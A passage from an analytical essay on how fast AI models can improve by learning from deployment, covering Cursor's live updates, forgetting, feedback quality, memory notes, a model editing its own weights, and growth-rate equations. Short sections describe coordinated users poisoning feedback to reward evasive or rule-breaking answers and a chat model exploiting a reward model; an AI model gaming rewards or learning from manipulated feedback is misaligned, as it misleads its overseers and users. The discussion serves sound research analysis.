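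The live updates to Composer 1.5's weights also could not carry over to Composer 2, because Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, while Composer 1 and 1.5 shared an older base model. Any lessons from 1.5's users had to reach Composer 2 in another way, such as through saved records.

The five-hour updates and the named versions appear to serve different purposes. Live updates adjusted a finished model to its users and improved the behaviour Cursor measured by a few percent. The large gains on difficult tasks came with training projects that lasted weeks or months. The comparison is imperfect because the 2.28% rise in persistent edits and the 17-point rise on a test are on different measures. But Cassano described the relationship in much the same way, saying that live training can only improve a model that is already good, because people will not use a bad one, and without users there is no feedback.

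User data can also improve a model through the slower route of a full training run. Before Cursor announced in August that it had become part of SpaceX (Cursor, 2026), it had trained Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They used trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with agents (Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*). Improvement from that data counts as coming from deployment, but it had to wait for the training run.

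The Grok 4.5 data also mistakenly included an old copy of Cursor's own code, which gave the model an unfair advantage on CursorBench. A company that tests each update on its own past work has to keep that work out of the training data, or its regression tests will miss declines.

Cursor attributes the later Grok 4.7's improvements to a larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours (*Introducing Grok 4.7*). Cursor has the best-documented fast update loop, but it still relied on slower training for its most capable models.

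### Recommendation and advertising

Companies that use models to choose which ads and videos to show have updated them quickly for much longer. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (He, Pan et al., 2014) trained models on one day's data and tested them on the days that followed. The predictions became less accurate as the models aged. Retraining every day instead of every week reduced the prediction error by about 1%.

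Users who click on an advertisement usually do so quickly, but nothing records the moment a user decides not to. Facebook's system therefore had to wait for a set period before it recorded that a user had ignored an advertisement. A shorter wait mislabels more late clicks as refusals, while a longer wait makes the training data older. The RLinf team faced the same tradeoff with code completion and counted a suggestion as rejected if the user had not accepted it within ten seconds.

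*Monolith* (2022), by Zhuoran Liu, Zou and colleagues, describes a recommendation system from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The researchers tested how often to send new weights to the model that makes predictions. On a public advertising dataset, the model did better with updates every hour than every five hours, and slightly better again with updates every 30 minutes. In its live product, ByteDance sends new values every minute for the numbers that represent individual users and videos with recent activity. It updates the rest of the model much less often.

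A large part of this benefit comes from keeping up with the world. A model trained yesterday has no data on a video uploaded this morning. If a company switches from weekly to daily training and its model's error falls by 1%, that reduction happens once, not every day. Fresh training would help a coding assistant in the same way with a new version of a programming library, but less with the date order in a programmer's files, which may stay the same for years.

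### Where fast updating works

Documented cases among other language-model providers are hard to find. Jain wrote in 2025 that most of them train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a named model every few months. In February 2026 Elon Musk promised weekly improvements to xAI's Grok 4.20. *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a blog post by the shop Basenor, describes this as continual learning from use, but the two versions it dates are two weeks apart. Basenor infers the learning method from Musk's promise in another post, *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*. xAI could keep that promise by changing the model's instructions or tools, so this isn't good evidence that it updates the weights weekly.

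Tab, Composer and the advertising systems each have a narrow task. An advertising model predicts clicks, and Cassano says Composer is meant only for software engineering inside Cursor. A company can build a useful release test for such a model more easily than for one that also gives medical advice.

Systems that update within hours also receive feedback before the next cycle begins. Cursor is currently trying to shorten Composer's five-hour update cycle, but Cassano expects to lengthen it as the agent takes on longer tasks. If a model works for eight hours before anyone looks at the result, a five-hour cycle ends too soon to use that feedback.

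How often a system can update depends as much on its traffic as on how quickly its developer can train and test it. If a session contains 100,000 tokens, a batch of two billion tokens requires 20,000 sessions, which would take 20 days for an agent that completes 1,000 sessions a day.

Mistakes must also be easy to reverse, because live training makes every new version partly an experiment on its users. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion or undo an edit, and a company can return to the previous checkpoint. But restoring a checkpoint does not recover a payment that an agent has sent to the wrong account.

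## What limits continual updating of general models

Cursor's fast updates work on models with one narrow job. People ask ChatGPT about blood tests as well as code, so OpenAI would have to check that an update to how it writes dates doesn't make its medical answers worse. OpenAI would also have to decide which users the change should apply to, since an American programmer may want the month first.

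### New training damages old skills

A model's skills share the same weights, so a change that teaches it about dates can also alter its answers about medicine. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, with invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They taught Qwen3-4B, a small open model, twenty of these facts one after another, then tested it on the first nineteen. Some questions tested recall of a fact, and others required the model to use it, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

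When the training repeated each fact in the same two formats, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly. With 24 varied examples of each fact, it answered 46% correctly. A second experiment traced the difference to the later training. The model correctly answered 44% to 48% of questions about an early fact if ten later facts were taught with varied examples, but only 8% to 9% if they were taught with repeated statements. How it had learned the early fact made no clear difference. A company therefore can't protect a lesson just by teaching it with varied examples, because later training on repeated statements can undo it.

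In 54 cases, the model had forgotten a fact and failed every question about it, but still assigned the sentence stating that fact a higher probability than before training. The median case kept 69% of the original increase in log-probability, so a short reminder might be enough to restore some of the facts.

Developers can also reduce forgetting through rehearsal, which mixes old examples into each new round of training. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, taught models several tasks in sequence. After five later updates, one model retained 19% of its first task without rehearsal and 85% with it. In two six-task runs, a model with 8 billion weights retained at least 92.8% of what it had first learned on every earlier task. But the model became worse at learning, with its recall of newly taught material falling from 76% to 38% over one run and from 82% to 45% over the other.

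Some of that decline may be specific to the method, which stores each change in the small gaps between the values that a compressed model can represent. These gaps fill up, although the researchers made new room after every second task. Scores on three general tests also fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points over a full cycle, and the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell by 13.7 points.

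The amount of rehearsal also grows as lessons accumulate. If a company teaches one lesson a day and rehearses every earlier lesson alongside it, adding 365 lessons in a year takes 365 × 364 / 2 = 66,430 rehearsals. The company could instead rehearse a fixed number of old lessons each day, but then each would be rehearsed less often as the total grew. It also needs to have kept the old examples, and any skill it leaves out will go unrehearsed.

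### Whether on-policy training forgets less

Forgetting may also depend on who wrote the training answers. In ordinary supervised training, a model learns to copy answers from a person or another model, and its weights may have to change a lot to produce them. Training on on-policy data adjusts answers the model already gives. This difference could matter because a model forgets more when an update changes it more, according to earlier work that O'Neill and colleagues cite.

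Dong and colleagues tested this with the game Frozen Lake. The teacher was a copy of the model that could read lessons from earlier games, and the student had to learn to play without them. In the on-policy version, the student wrote its own responses, and the teacher's probabilities were used to adjust them. In the off-policy version, the student copied the teacher's responses. The on-policy student won more games, and its score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, stayed close to the original, while the off-policy student's IFEval score clearly declined. Two 2025 papers they cite, *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*, also found that on-policy training reduces forgetting, and *RL's Razor* makes the claim specifically for reinforcement learning.

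The experiment with invented facts gave more mixed results. After twenty facts, the model correctly answered 13% of questions about the earlier ones when it had learned from a teacher's answers, and 27% to 31% when it had learned from its own (on-policy training). Ordinary supervised training on varied, well-written examples reached 46%. These scores combine how well the model learned each fact with how much it later forgot, so on-policy training may have caused less forgetting but scored lower than this supervised training because it taught the facts less well initially.

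Supervised training can also do great damage if the answers are poor. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in two ways on the same real conversations. When the model copied the logged answers, its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. When it used the users' follow-up messages to reassess those answers, its win rate rose to 46.1%. The comparison is weak evidence about forgetting, because some of the answers came from older, weaker models and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. But it does show that developers shouldn't train a model on its predecessors' answers indiscriminately.

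On-policy training therefore looks like the safer way to adjust behaviour, while good written examples may still be better for teaching new facts.

### Corrections that are unclear or conflict

Much of what users write back is hard to learn from. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, identified a problem, was specific and could be acted on. The feedback met all four conditions in 97.0% of tasks with simulated users but 50.4% of tasks with real users, even though the real-user collection had already been selected for feedback. Experiments with simulated users therefore probably make learning from deployment look easier than it is.

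Selecting which conversations to train on helps. The main experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues used a collection that keeps about 3% of the original conversations, mostly those in which users complained or asked for changes. Training on it raised Qwen3-8B's score on hard maths and coding questions from 14.0 to 15.5. Training on the same number of randomly chosen conversations lowered the score to 13.4, although helpfulness still improved slightly. Even with the selected conversations, the smaller Qwen3-4B's score on these questions fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

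A perfectly clear correction can still be wrong for somebody else. Suppose 60% of users want the day first, 40% want the month first, and nothing in their requests shows which. If the model puts the day first with probability *q*, the share of satisfied users is

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*.

This is highest when *q* = 1, so training pushes the model to put the day first every time. That satisfies 60% of users, but the other 40% get the wrong order on every request. More corrections would not raise the 60%, because the model needs information about the particular user or project.

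Li and colleagues try to separate these cases before training. They split each message into parts and classify each part by its relation to the original task. A "fix" is something every correct answer needs, a "spec" is an optional refinement, and a "null" gives no reliable direction. For example, if a user asks for a short explanation of a scientific idea, correcting a factual error is a fix, a request to use a kitchen analogy is a spec, and a request for an unrelated poem is a null.

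Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the parts in the real-user data as fixes, 43% as optional refinements and 38% as giving no reliable direction. If this classification is roughly right, only about a fifth of the feedback justifies changing the model's default behaviour for everyone.

When a programmer complains that a model wrote dates with the month first, the model can correct its edit by reading the programmer's existing files, which put the day first. The lesson that applies to other users is to check their files for the date format. A model that learned to always put the day first would get the dates wrong for the next American programmer.

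Li and colleagues train one small set of extra weights on the fixes and another on the refinements. The model produces an answer with the first set, then uses the second to add a learned refinement only if it suits the request and the answer lacks it. The table compares this method with other ways of using past feedback, using MemoryBench, which tests models on new requests after a period of simulated feedback.

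| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Looking up old conversations | 48.8 to 49.0 | 49.4 to 49.6 |
| Four memory systems | 43.0 to 47.5 | 43.4 to 48.1 |
| Self-distillation from whole messages | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| Separate training on fixes and refinements | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Using separate weights for the two kinds of feedback seems to matter. Training Ministral3-14B on both through the same set of weights lowered its score from 53.2 to about 51. In another test, leaving out the training examples in which the second set of weights should leave an answer alone had a larger effect, lowering the model's score for following instructions from 69.7 to 57.6.

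Training on real feedback produced smaller improvements. Ministral3-14B's instruction-following score rose by 3.8 points, but its win rate on new requests like those in the training data rose by only about one point. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, did not improve.

### Manipulated feedback

A general model with millions of users will also receive dishonest feedback from people who want to change it for their own purposes. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that repeated interactions could reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers, and that their method cannot by itself tell hostile feedback from harmless feedback. They did not measure how easily this could happen.

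One of their experiments suggests why manipulation is hard to prevent. A simulated user consistently preferred one style for 250 interactions, then switched to the opposite, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned. An honest user who changes their mind would want this, but a model that adapts this readily would also adapt to a persistent manipulator.

The risk of manipulation by a coordinated group is probably greatest for rare requests. On a common topic, ordinary users will greatly outnumber the group, but on an obscure one the group may provide most of the feedback. A developer can limit how much any account contributes and look for unusual patterns. These checks work better with more data, so a developer has reason to wait before updating. A five-hour cycle leaves little time to notice a pattern that develops over weeks.

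When a model adapts to each user individually, a user who misleads their copy mostly affects their own answers, but good corrections don't reach other users either.

### How long the gains continue

Even if a developer solves these problems for one update, rapid progress requires the next update to help too. Dong and colleagues alternated between play and training to test whether each new update still helped. The table gives the share of games won in the first round.

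| Game and model | Before learning | While reading its lessons | After training on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |

This first loop improved performance by a factor of 2.9 on Sokoban and 4.3 on Frozen Lake. The model had to summarise its experience before training on it, since training on raw records of Sokoban games raised the win rate only from 7.5% to 7.8%. It also learned more from its own games than from a stronger model's. Lessons from the larger Qwen3-4B raised the Frozen Lake model only to 22.7%, perhaps because they described strategies the smaller model could not carry out.

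The researchers ran a third round and report further improvement, but they plot the later win rates without giving exact figures. In Frozen Lake, the second round could not match the first round's 4.3-fold gain, because that would have taken the win rate to 132%. In Sokoban, the second round could have matched the first round's factor, but a third gain of that size would have pushed the win rate past 100%. A shrinking factor on a fixed set of puzzles therefore wouldn't prove that learning had slowed, since a model that wins nearly every game has little left to gain. Testing for a slowdown would require making the puzzles harder as the model improved.

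Within each round, most of the improvement came in the first 20 training steps. The improved model then played new games, which provided material for further improvement. This is evidence that a second loop can produce some additional improvement, at least in simple games.

Li and colleagues ran two rounds of training on a wider range of tasks. They trained a model on feedback from half of the tasks, had the improved model attempt the other half, and trained it again on the reactions to its answers. The model improved in both rounds under every method they compared, and their own method's lead grew. Two rounds are too few to show a trend, and the feedback came from simulated users.

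Kleine Buening and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B three compatible preferences, one after another, over 1,500 interactions with simulated users. The model kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones. But as far as the results show, learning the first preference did not make it better at learning the second.

### Notes in place of new weights

A developer can avoid retraining by having the model write down what it learned and read the note when a similar task comes up. This is much faster, since the next conversation can use the note as soon as the system has stored it. It can also be more reliable for facts. When O'Neill and colleagues put an invented fact in the prompt, the unmodified model answered 91% of questions correctly, compared with 46% after it had learned twenty facts in its weights, though they marked the prompted answers more leniently.

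*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested note-taking by AI agents on 97 simulated banking conversations. In each conversation, the agent had to find the right rules among about 700 policy documents and take the correct actions on a customer's account. Every agent could search the documents, but only some could also write notes after a conversation and search those notes later. The agents went through the full set four times.

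| Agent | No notes | Notes from learning only whether it succeeded | Notes from corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first pass, then 18, 16 and 23 on the next three. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 26 to 48. These large improvements required no change to the weights and came as quickly as the feedback did.

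The experiment was unusually favourable to notes, though. After each failure, the agent received the exact sequence of actions that would have succeeded, then tried the same task again with a newly simulated customer. Real corrections may be late, incomplete or wrong. The researchers ran each condition only once, and their company makes the memory system they tested.

The notes also helped very little with other tasks. By the time an agent reached the last task on its first pass, its memory already held lessons from most of the others, but first-pass success was about the same as without notes. Tablan and colleagues suggest this is because each task depends on its own rule. A bank with recurring problems could still benefit greatly, but once it had a good note for every common problem, more notes would add little.

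Li and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Training on selected feedback made models better on new requests. The memory systems they compared made models slightly worse, perhaps because a note about one user's report distracts the model when another user asks for a poem.

A note can tell an agent that a bank requires a certain form or that a project writes the day first in dates, but it can't easily provide a skill that nobody knows how to write down, such as noticing a subtle flaw in a long proof. Even on the banking test, the best models succeeded only about 40% of the time when earlier researchers put the essential documents directly into the prompt, so missing information was only part of the problem.

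Notes also take up space in the model's context window. In Dong and colleagues' games, reading more lessons helped at first but stopped helping as the lessons filled it. Training on the lessons raised the win rate further, from 23.8% to 31.1% in Frozen Lake, so updating the weights provided a benefit that the written lessons alone could not.

Unlike trained weights, notes remain usable when a company replaces its base model. Mistral Large solved 28.9% of the banking tasks with notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 17.0% with its own. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved with Mistral Large's notes, from 24.8% to 31.4%. A company could therefore use notes for urgent lessons and later train the useful ones into the weights, where they no longer take up space. That training would still have to go through the slower deployment loop.

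### A model that edited its own weights

Models may also be able to change their weights without ordinary training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote its own training examples and instructions for the update, but a conventional training program still adjusted the weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) removed that program and gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to its own weights and its graded answers to maths problems. The model could write code to change the weights and run itself up to 20 times to test the result.

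In the main experiment, the model's edit got a final check on a separate set of practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on a single graphics processor.

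Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the three edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, all compared with the original model. If each session had built on the last and added the same number of points, the total would have been 11.1. The actual improvement was 6.6, because the edits were alternatives and the last happened to be the best. The researchers describe the model in use as only getting better over the eight sessions, but three independent gains would arrive in rising order one time in six by chance.

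To test for compounding, the researchers could start a new session from the edited model and see whether it produces a further improvement. The second gain might be much smaller, because the 6.6-point edit mainly helped the model stop and answer, and a model that already stops reliably cannot gain from that repair again. The edit changed one setting in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then ran out of space. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. In an earlier session with a tighter limit, 80.5% of the original model's answers ran out of space, but 96% of those it finished were correct, which suggests it could already solve many of these problems.

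A related experiment at MIT fits this explanation. The Rio Times reports that GPT-6 Astra edited a small model that often repeated itself, raising its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra could not improve another small model, Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeated itself.

The result from Fan and colleagues may still be important because a model found a useful change to itself in hours. In the same family, the model with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion broke themselves by adding random changes. If the ability keeps growing with size, larger models may find improvements that do build on one another. The evidence comes from one preprint, and The Rio Times had found no independent replication by 26 November. The model also learned from practice problems with known answers, which users rarely give a deployed model.

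### What a general model can learn quickly

A model can already pick up preferences, facts and local procedures quickly. In the tests with simulated users, Qwen3-4B needed only 50 interactions to adopt a preferred writing style well enough to beat its original version more than 85% of the time. A model can use a new fact as soon as it is in the prompt, and a bank's agent can follow a corrected procedure in its next conversation. The number of these lessons is limited, because a user has only so many preferences and a bank only so many procedures. Learning them faster brings the benefit sooner but does not by itself make the next lesson more valuable.

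An improvement in a broad skill, such as solving unfamiliar problems or carrying out research, could help with almost everything the model does afterwards. The published experiments do not show a general model repeatedly making such gains from its users in quick succession. The closest evidence comes from a few rounds of simple games and two rounds with simulated users.

A stronger test would run about ten loops of deployment and retraining with real users, and measure each version on new, harder tasks. A second model would receive the same amount of training, but always on data from users of the original version. If the first model kept improving and its lead grew with each loop, then better data from each improved version would be helping to improve the next version. If the two models stayed level, faster loops would bring improvements sooner but would not make them compound.

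## What growth rate each loop time implies

Without evidence that gains from deployment compound, any growth rate for the loop is only how fast capability would grow if they did. This rate depends on the loop time, the gain per loop, and how much that gain shrinks when a company shortens the loop.

### The same gain in every loop

Suppose a company runs its loops one after another, each starting when the last one ends. With a loop time of *L* days, it completes 365/*L* loops a year. If each loop multiplies capability by *g*, the gain per loop, capability grows over the year by a factor of

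*g*^(365/*L*).

A 49-day loop repeats 7.4 times a year, so a gain of 10% per loop would roughly double capability in a year. The 49 days is OpenAI's median interval between new company bests in Epoch's 2026 data. It is only an example here, because OpenAI's actual loop time may be much longer. All the growth figures in the table are also illustrations.

| Loop time | Loops a year | Yearly growth at 2.28% per loop | Yearly growth at 10% per loop | Gain per loop needed to double in a year |
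|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | 1.02 times | 1.10 times | 100% |
| Six months | 2 | 1.05 times | 1.21 times | 41% |
| 49 days | 7.4 | 1.18 times | 2.03 times | 9.8% |
| One week | 52 | 3.2 times | 144 times | 1.3% |
| Five hours | 1,752 | About 10¹⁷ times | About 10⁷² times | 0.04% |

The 2.28% is the rise in persistent edits that Jackson and colleagues measured for Composer 1.5. If Cursor could repeat that gain every five hours, it would compound to a factor of about 10¹⁷ in a year. If task length grew by the same factor, an agent that could handle one-minute tasks in January could handle tasks lasting more than 200 billion years by December. The extrapolation fails even sooner for persistent edits. If 80% of edits persisted at the start, the share would reach 100% after ten loops, or about two days.

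The 2.28% gain may be the total from many cycles, so it should not be treated as the gain from one. If it came from the roughly 180 cycles that Composer 1.5 had time for, each cycle added only about 0.012%. At that pace, persistent edits would rise by 24% in a year, as long as the share had room to grow. The same published figure therefore implies yearly growth of 1.24 times if about 180 cycles produced it, and an absurd 10¹⁷ times if only one did.

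Measured gains are also uneven. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, partly by training on users' conversations. Meta deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, about five weeks apart on average, and tested new versions against older ones on randomly chosen users for seven days. One measure was engagement depth, the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all. Version 11 raised it by 18.2%, version 12 lowered it by 2.9%, and version 14 raised it by 11.2%.

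At ten versions a year, repeating version 11's result would multiply engagement depth by more than five, while repeating version 12's would cut it by a quarter, so a single release is a poor guide to *g*. Engagement is also a poor measure of capability, since people may chat for longer with a model that is no more capable. Not all of Meta's gains came from deployment, because paid annotators also wrote and ranked answers and the company changed its training methods.

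### How the gain shrinks with the loop

A shorter loop normally has less to learn from. A simple way to include this is to let the logarithm of the gain depend on the loop time:

ln *g* = *k* × *L*^*a*.

The logarithm is convenient because successive gains multiply, so their logarithms add. The constant *k* sets the size of the gain, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly it shrinks. A year contains 365/*L* loops, so the growth rate per year is

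(365/*L*) × *k* × *L*^*a* = 365 × *k* × *L*^(*a* − 1).

The next table shows how long capability takes to double for three values of *a*. The starting point, a one-year loop that doubles capability, is invented.

| Loop time | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 365 days | 365 days | 365 days |
| Six months | 183 days | 258 days | 365 days |
| 49 days | 49 days | 134 days | 365 days |
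| One week | 7 days | 51 days | 365 days |
| Five hours | 5 hours | 9 days | 365 days |

With *a* = 0, a loop brings the same gain however short it is. This could be roughly true when much of the feedback in a long loop is repetition. Suppose 10,000 programmers complain about the date order during a six-month loop, and 500 complaints would have been enough to correct it. The other 9,500 add very little. With a one-month loop, the correction would go out sooner and users would begin to expose the next fault.

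With *a* = 1, the model learns the same amount from every record, whichever version produced it. It then learns as much from twelve monthly loops as from one yearly loop, so a shorter loop brings each improvement earlier but doesn't make growth faster.

An exponent of 0.5 lies between these cases. A loop four times as long brings twice the logarithmic gain, because the later records partly repeat the earlier ones. Even this exponent can't hold for the shortest loops, since it implies that a five-hour loop would double capability every nine days, or multiply it by four trillion in a year. As loops shorten, each batch eventually becomes too small for training to separate useful patterns from noise. The exponent could then rise above one, in which case shortening the loop further would slow growth.

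The exponent probably depends on the loop time. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) contains an equation that helps to show why. It describes a company's stock of useful data *D* as

*D*′ = *ηQ* − *μD*,

where *Q* is the amount of use, *η* is the rate at which use becomes good training data, and *μ* is the rate at which old data lose their value as users' requests change. Suppose use is constant and the company collects a new stock in each loop. The useful data at the end of a loop are then

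(*ηQ*/*μ*) × (1 − e^(−*μL*)).

For a short loop, the amount of useful data is nearly *ηQL*, so halving the loop time roughly halves the data. For a very long loop, it approaches *ηQ*/*μ*, because records go out of date as fast as new ones arrive. If the logarithmic gain is proportional to useful data, *a* is close to one for short loops and close to zero for long ones.

Suppose data lose half their value every 90 days, another invented figure. For a one-year loop, the exponent is then 0.18 and growth is 33% as fast as it would be with instant retraining. The corresponding figures are 0.46 and 54% for a six-month loop, 0.82 and 83% for a 49-day loop, and 0.97 and 97% for a one-week loop. Shortening the loop from a year to 49 days would therefore multiply the growth rate by two and a half, while shortening it from a week to five hours would add less than 3%.

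Meta's experience suggests another reason long loops waste data. Its reward model scored version 12 above the previous version on 70.7% of prompts from real users but only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. According to Nie and colleagues, training had led the chat model to produce responses that the reward model could not score reliably. Meta now aims for a predicted win rate of about 60% and tries to stay below 65%. If a company can change a model only by a limited amount before it needs new user feedback, waiting twice as long for more data does not let it make a change twice as large. That favours shorter loops, at least until each change becomes too small to measure.

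The record scores on Epoch's index seem to fit *a* = 1. After August 2025, the average interval between records fell from 66 days to 44, and the average step fell from 2.7 points to 1.8. Both fell by about a third, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.99.

The steps include every source of progress, and the intervals between them are not loop times, so this comparison does not estimate *a* for learning from deployment. If more computing power drives progress at a steady pace, each release contains less of that progress when releases are more frequent. The comparison still shows why it is a mistake to compound the gain from a past release at a faster release rate.

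To measure *a* for deployment, a developer would have to run the same product at two loop times, with the same amount of training and the same number of users for each. None of the published results from Cursor, Meta or the advertising companies makes that comparison for a general model.

### Growth when the lessons arrive late

When a company prepares several versions in parallel, improvements can reach users steadily. The age of the data then limits growth, because the company improves today's model with data from the weaker model that users had one loop time ago.

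If *x*(*t*) is capability at time *t*, this relation is

*x*′(*t*) = *r* × *x*(*t* − *L*).

The left side is the current speed of improvement, and *r* is the growth rate that the company would achieve without any delay. To find steady growth, suppose that capability follows e^(*λt*). The equation becomes

*λ*e^(*λt*) = *r*e^(*λ*(*t* − *L*)),

and dividing both sides by e^(*λt*) gives

*λ* = *r*e^(−*λL*).

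The growth rate *λ* appears on both sides because fast growth makes old experience more out of date. The same result is easier to check in terms of doubling times. If capability would double every *T*₀ without delay, it doubles with delay every

*T* = *T*₀ × 2^(*L*/*T*).

If *T*₀ is three months and the loop takes six months, capability doubles every six months. This is consistent because at that rate, the model users had six months ago was half as capable as the present one, so improvement runs at half speed and the doubling time rises from three months to six.

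The table gives the doubling time in months for three speeds. These speeds are assumptions, not measurements of how fast models learn from deployment.

| Loop time | 12 months without delay | 3 months without delay | 1 month without delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 18.7 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| 6 months | 15.7 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 months | 13.9 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 49 days | 13.1 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| One week | 12.2 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
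| Five hours | 12.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

In the middle column, cutting the loop from a year to a week shortens the doubling time from 8.2 months to 3.2 months, which is 97% of the improvement that eliminating the delay could bring. Making the loop about 34 times shorter again, from a week to five hours, reduces the doubling time by less than five days.

The delay matters only in proportion to how much the model improves before it learns from its experience. With a one-week loop and a doubling time of 3.2 months, the experience comes from a model about 5% less capable than today's, so even instant learning could recover only that 5%. With a one-year loop, which implies slower growth, the experience comes from a model little more than a third as capable as today's, so faster learning could recover much more.

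A week is therefore a short loop only if capability would take much longer than a week to double. In the last column, where capability would double every month without any delay, a week's delay lengthens the doubling time by 15%. When the loop is as long as the undelayed doubling time, as when both are three months, doubling takes 56% longer.

The last column also shows that a long loop reduces the benefit of other improvements. Suppose a company with a one-year loop finds a method that triples how quickly its model could learn. Without the delay, capability would double in one month instead of three. With it, the doubling time falls only from 8.2 months to 5.1, because the company still learns from year-old experience.

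The equation assumes that progress never becomes harder. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies a fuller version for a different feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. Written with the same letters, it is

*λ* + *d* = *r*e^(−*λL*),

where *d* is the drag from improvements that become harder to find. Here *λ* is the rate at which a small lead over the expected path grows. If *r* is smaller than *d*, the lead fades, and shortening the loop cannot turn the fading into growth. The loop time decides how fast a self-reinforcing process runs, but not whether the process reinforces itself.

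If *r* is larger than *d*, the growth rate stays below ln(*r*/*d*)/*L*, even if *r* and *d* become very large. For example, if *r* is twice *d*, a lead can double at most once per loop. Burtsev assumes a delay of half a year, so the shortest possible doubling time in that example would be six months. More computing or more researchers could bring growth closer to this limit, but only a shorter loop could raise the limit itself.

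For deployment, *d* would include the effect of fixing the easiest complaints first. The few experiments with repeated loops are too short to show whether *r* or *d* is larger. The doubling times in the table are calculated with *d* set to zero, so they are optimistic for any given *r*.

### Adding up the stages

The loop time in the delay equation includes training and every other stage of the loop. The table below gives an example for a coding agent whose developer wants to learn whether users accept its code and whether that code lasts. It combines stage times from different products with some plausible assumptions, so the total is illustrative. The last column assumes that capability would double every three months (91 days) without delay.

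| Stage | Days | Where the figure comes from | Loop without this stage | Doubling time without this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting to see whether the code lasts | 40 | Median delay before people changed lines in 215 open-source projects | 67 days | 130 days |
| Building a scored task | 7 | One supplier's account | 100 days | 146 days |
| Waiting for the next training run | 15 | Assumed, with a new run every month | 92 days | 143 days |
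| Post-training | 30 | Assumed | 77 days | 135 days |
| Review and small trial | 15 | Assumed | 92 days | 143 days |
| Whole loop | 107 | Sum | | 150 days |

If training took no time, the loop would still last 77 days. Capability would double every 135 days instead of 150, about a tenth less time. The company would gain more from a reliable early sign that code will last, because waiting for results is the longest stage.

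Removing any stage that takes up a share *s* of the loop allows at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as many loops in a year. Training takes 28% of this loop, so removing it would let the company run at most 1.39 times as many loops. If the gain per loop shrank with *a* = 0.5, growth would be at most 1.18 times as fast, and with *a* = 1 it would not speed up at all.

Training time slows growth far more when a lesson has to go into a new base model. Extrapolating Epoch's trend to late 2026 gives a base run of 7.3 months. Adding that run makes the loop 329 days long and the doubling time 238 days. Avoiding it would cut the doubling time to 150 days, a much larger reduction than avoiding any other stage would give.

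Meta's chatbots show that quick feedback isn't enough either. One of the signals Meta used was whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes of an answer. Yet new versions came out about five weeks apart, and the online test alone took a week. Between collecting the feedback and running that test, Meta filtered the conversations, sent a selection to annotators, trained reward models on the results and trained the chat model in several steps. Nie and colleagues don't report how long each of these stages took, so we don't know which was slowest.

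A developer also saves less time by halving the same stage a second time. In the example, cutting training from 30 days to 15 saves 15 days, and halving it again saves seven and a half. After that, the other stages would make up more than 90% of the loop.

### How often to release

One entry in the table, the wait for the next training run, depends on how often a company chooses to start one. If it starts a run every month, a finished record waits half a month on average. More frequent runs would cut that wait, but each release requires a fixed amount of review, which may take money, staff time or a period of testing on users, such as Meta's seven-day trials.

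Suppose a review costs *c*, however small the update. Suppose also that improvements accumulate steadily between releases, and that holding back one day's worth of improvement for one day costs *h*. The unit of *h* is therefore money per day squared. If the company releases every *I* days, an average of *I*/2 days' worth of improvement is waiting at any time, so the total cost per day is

*c*/*I* + *hI*/2.

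The first part falls as releases become rarer, and the second part rises. The sum is smallest when its slope, −*c*/*I*² + *h*/2, is zero, which gives a best release interval of

*I* = √(2*c*/*h*).

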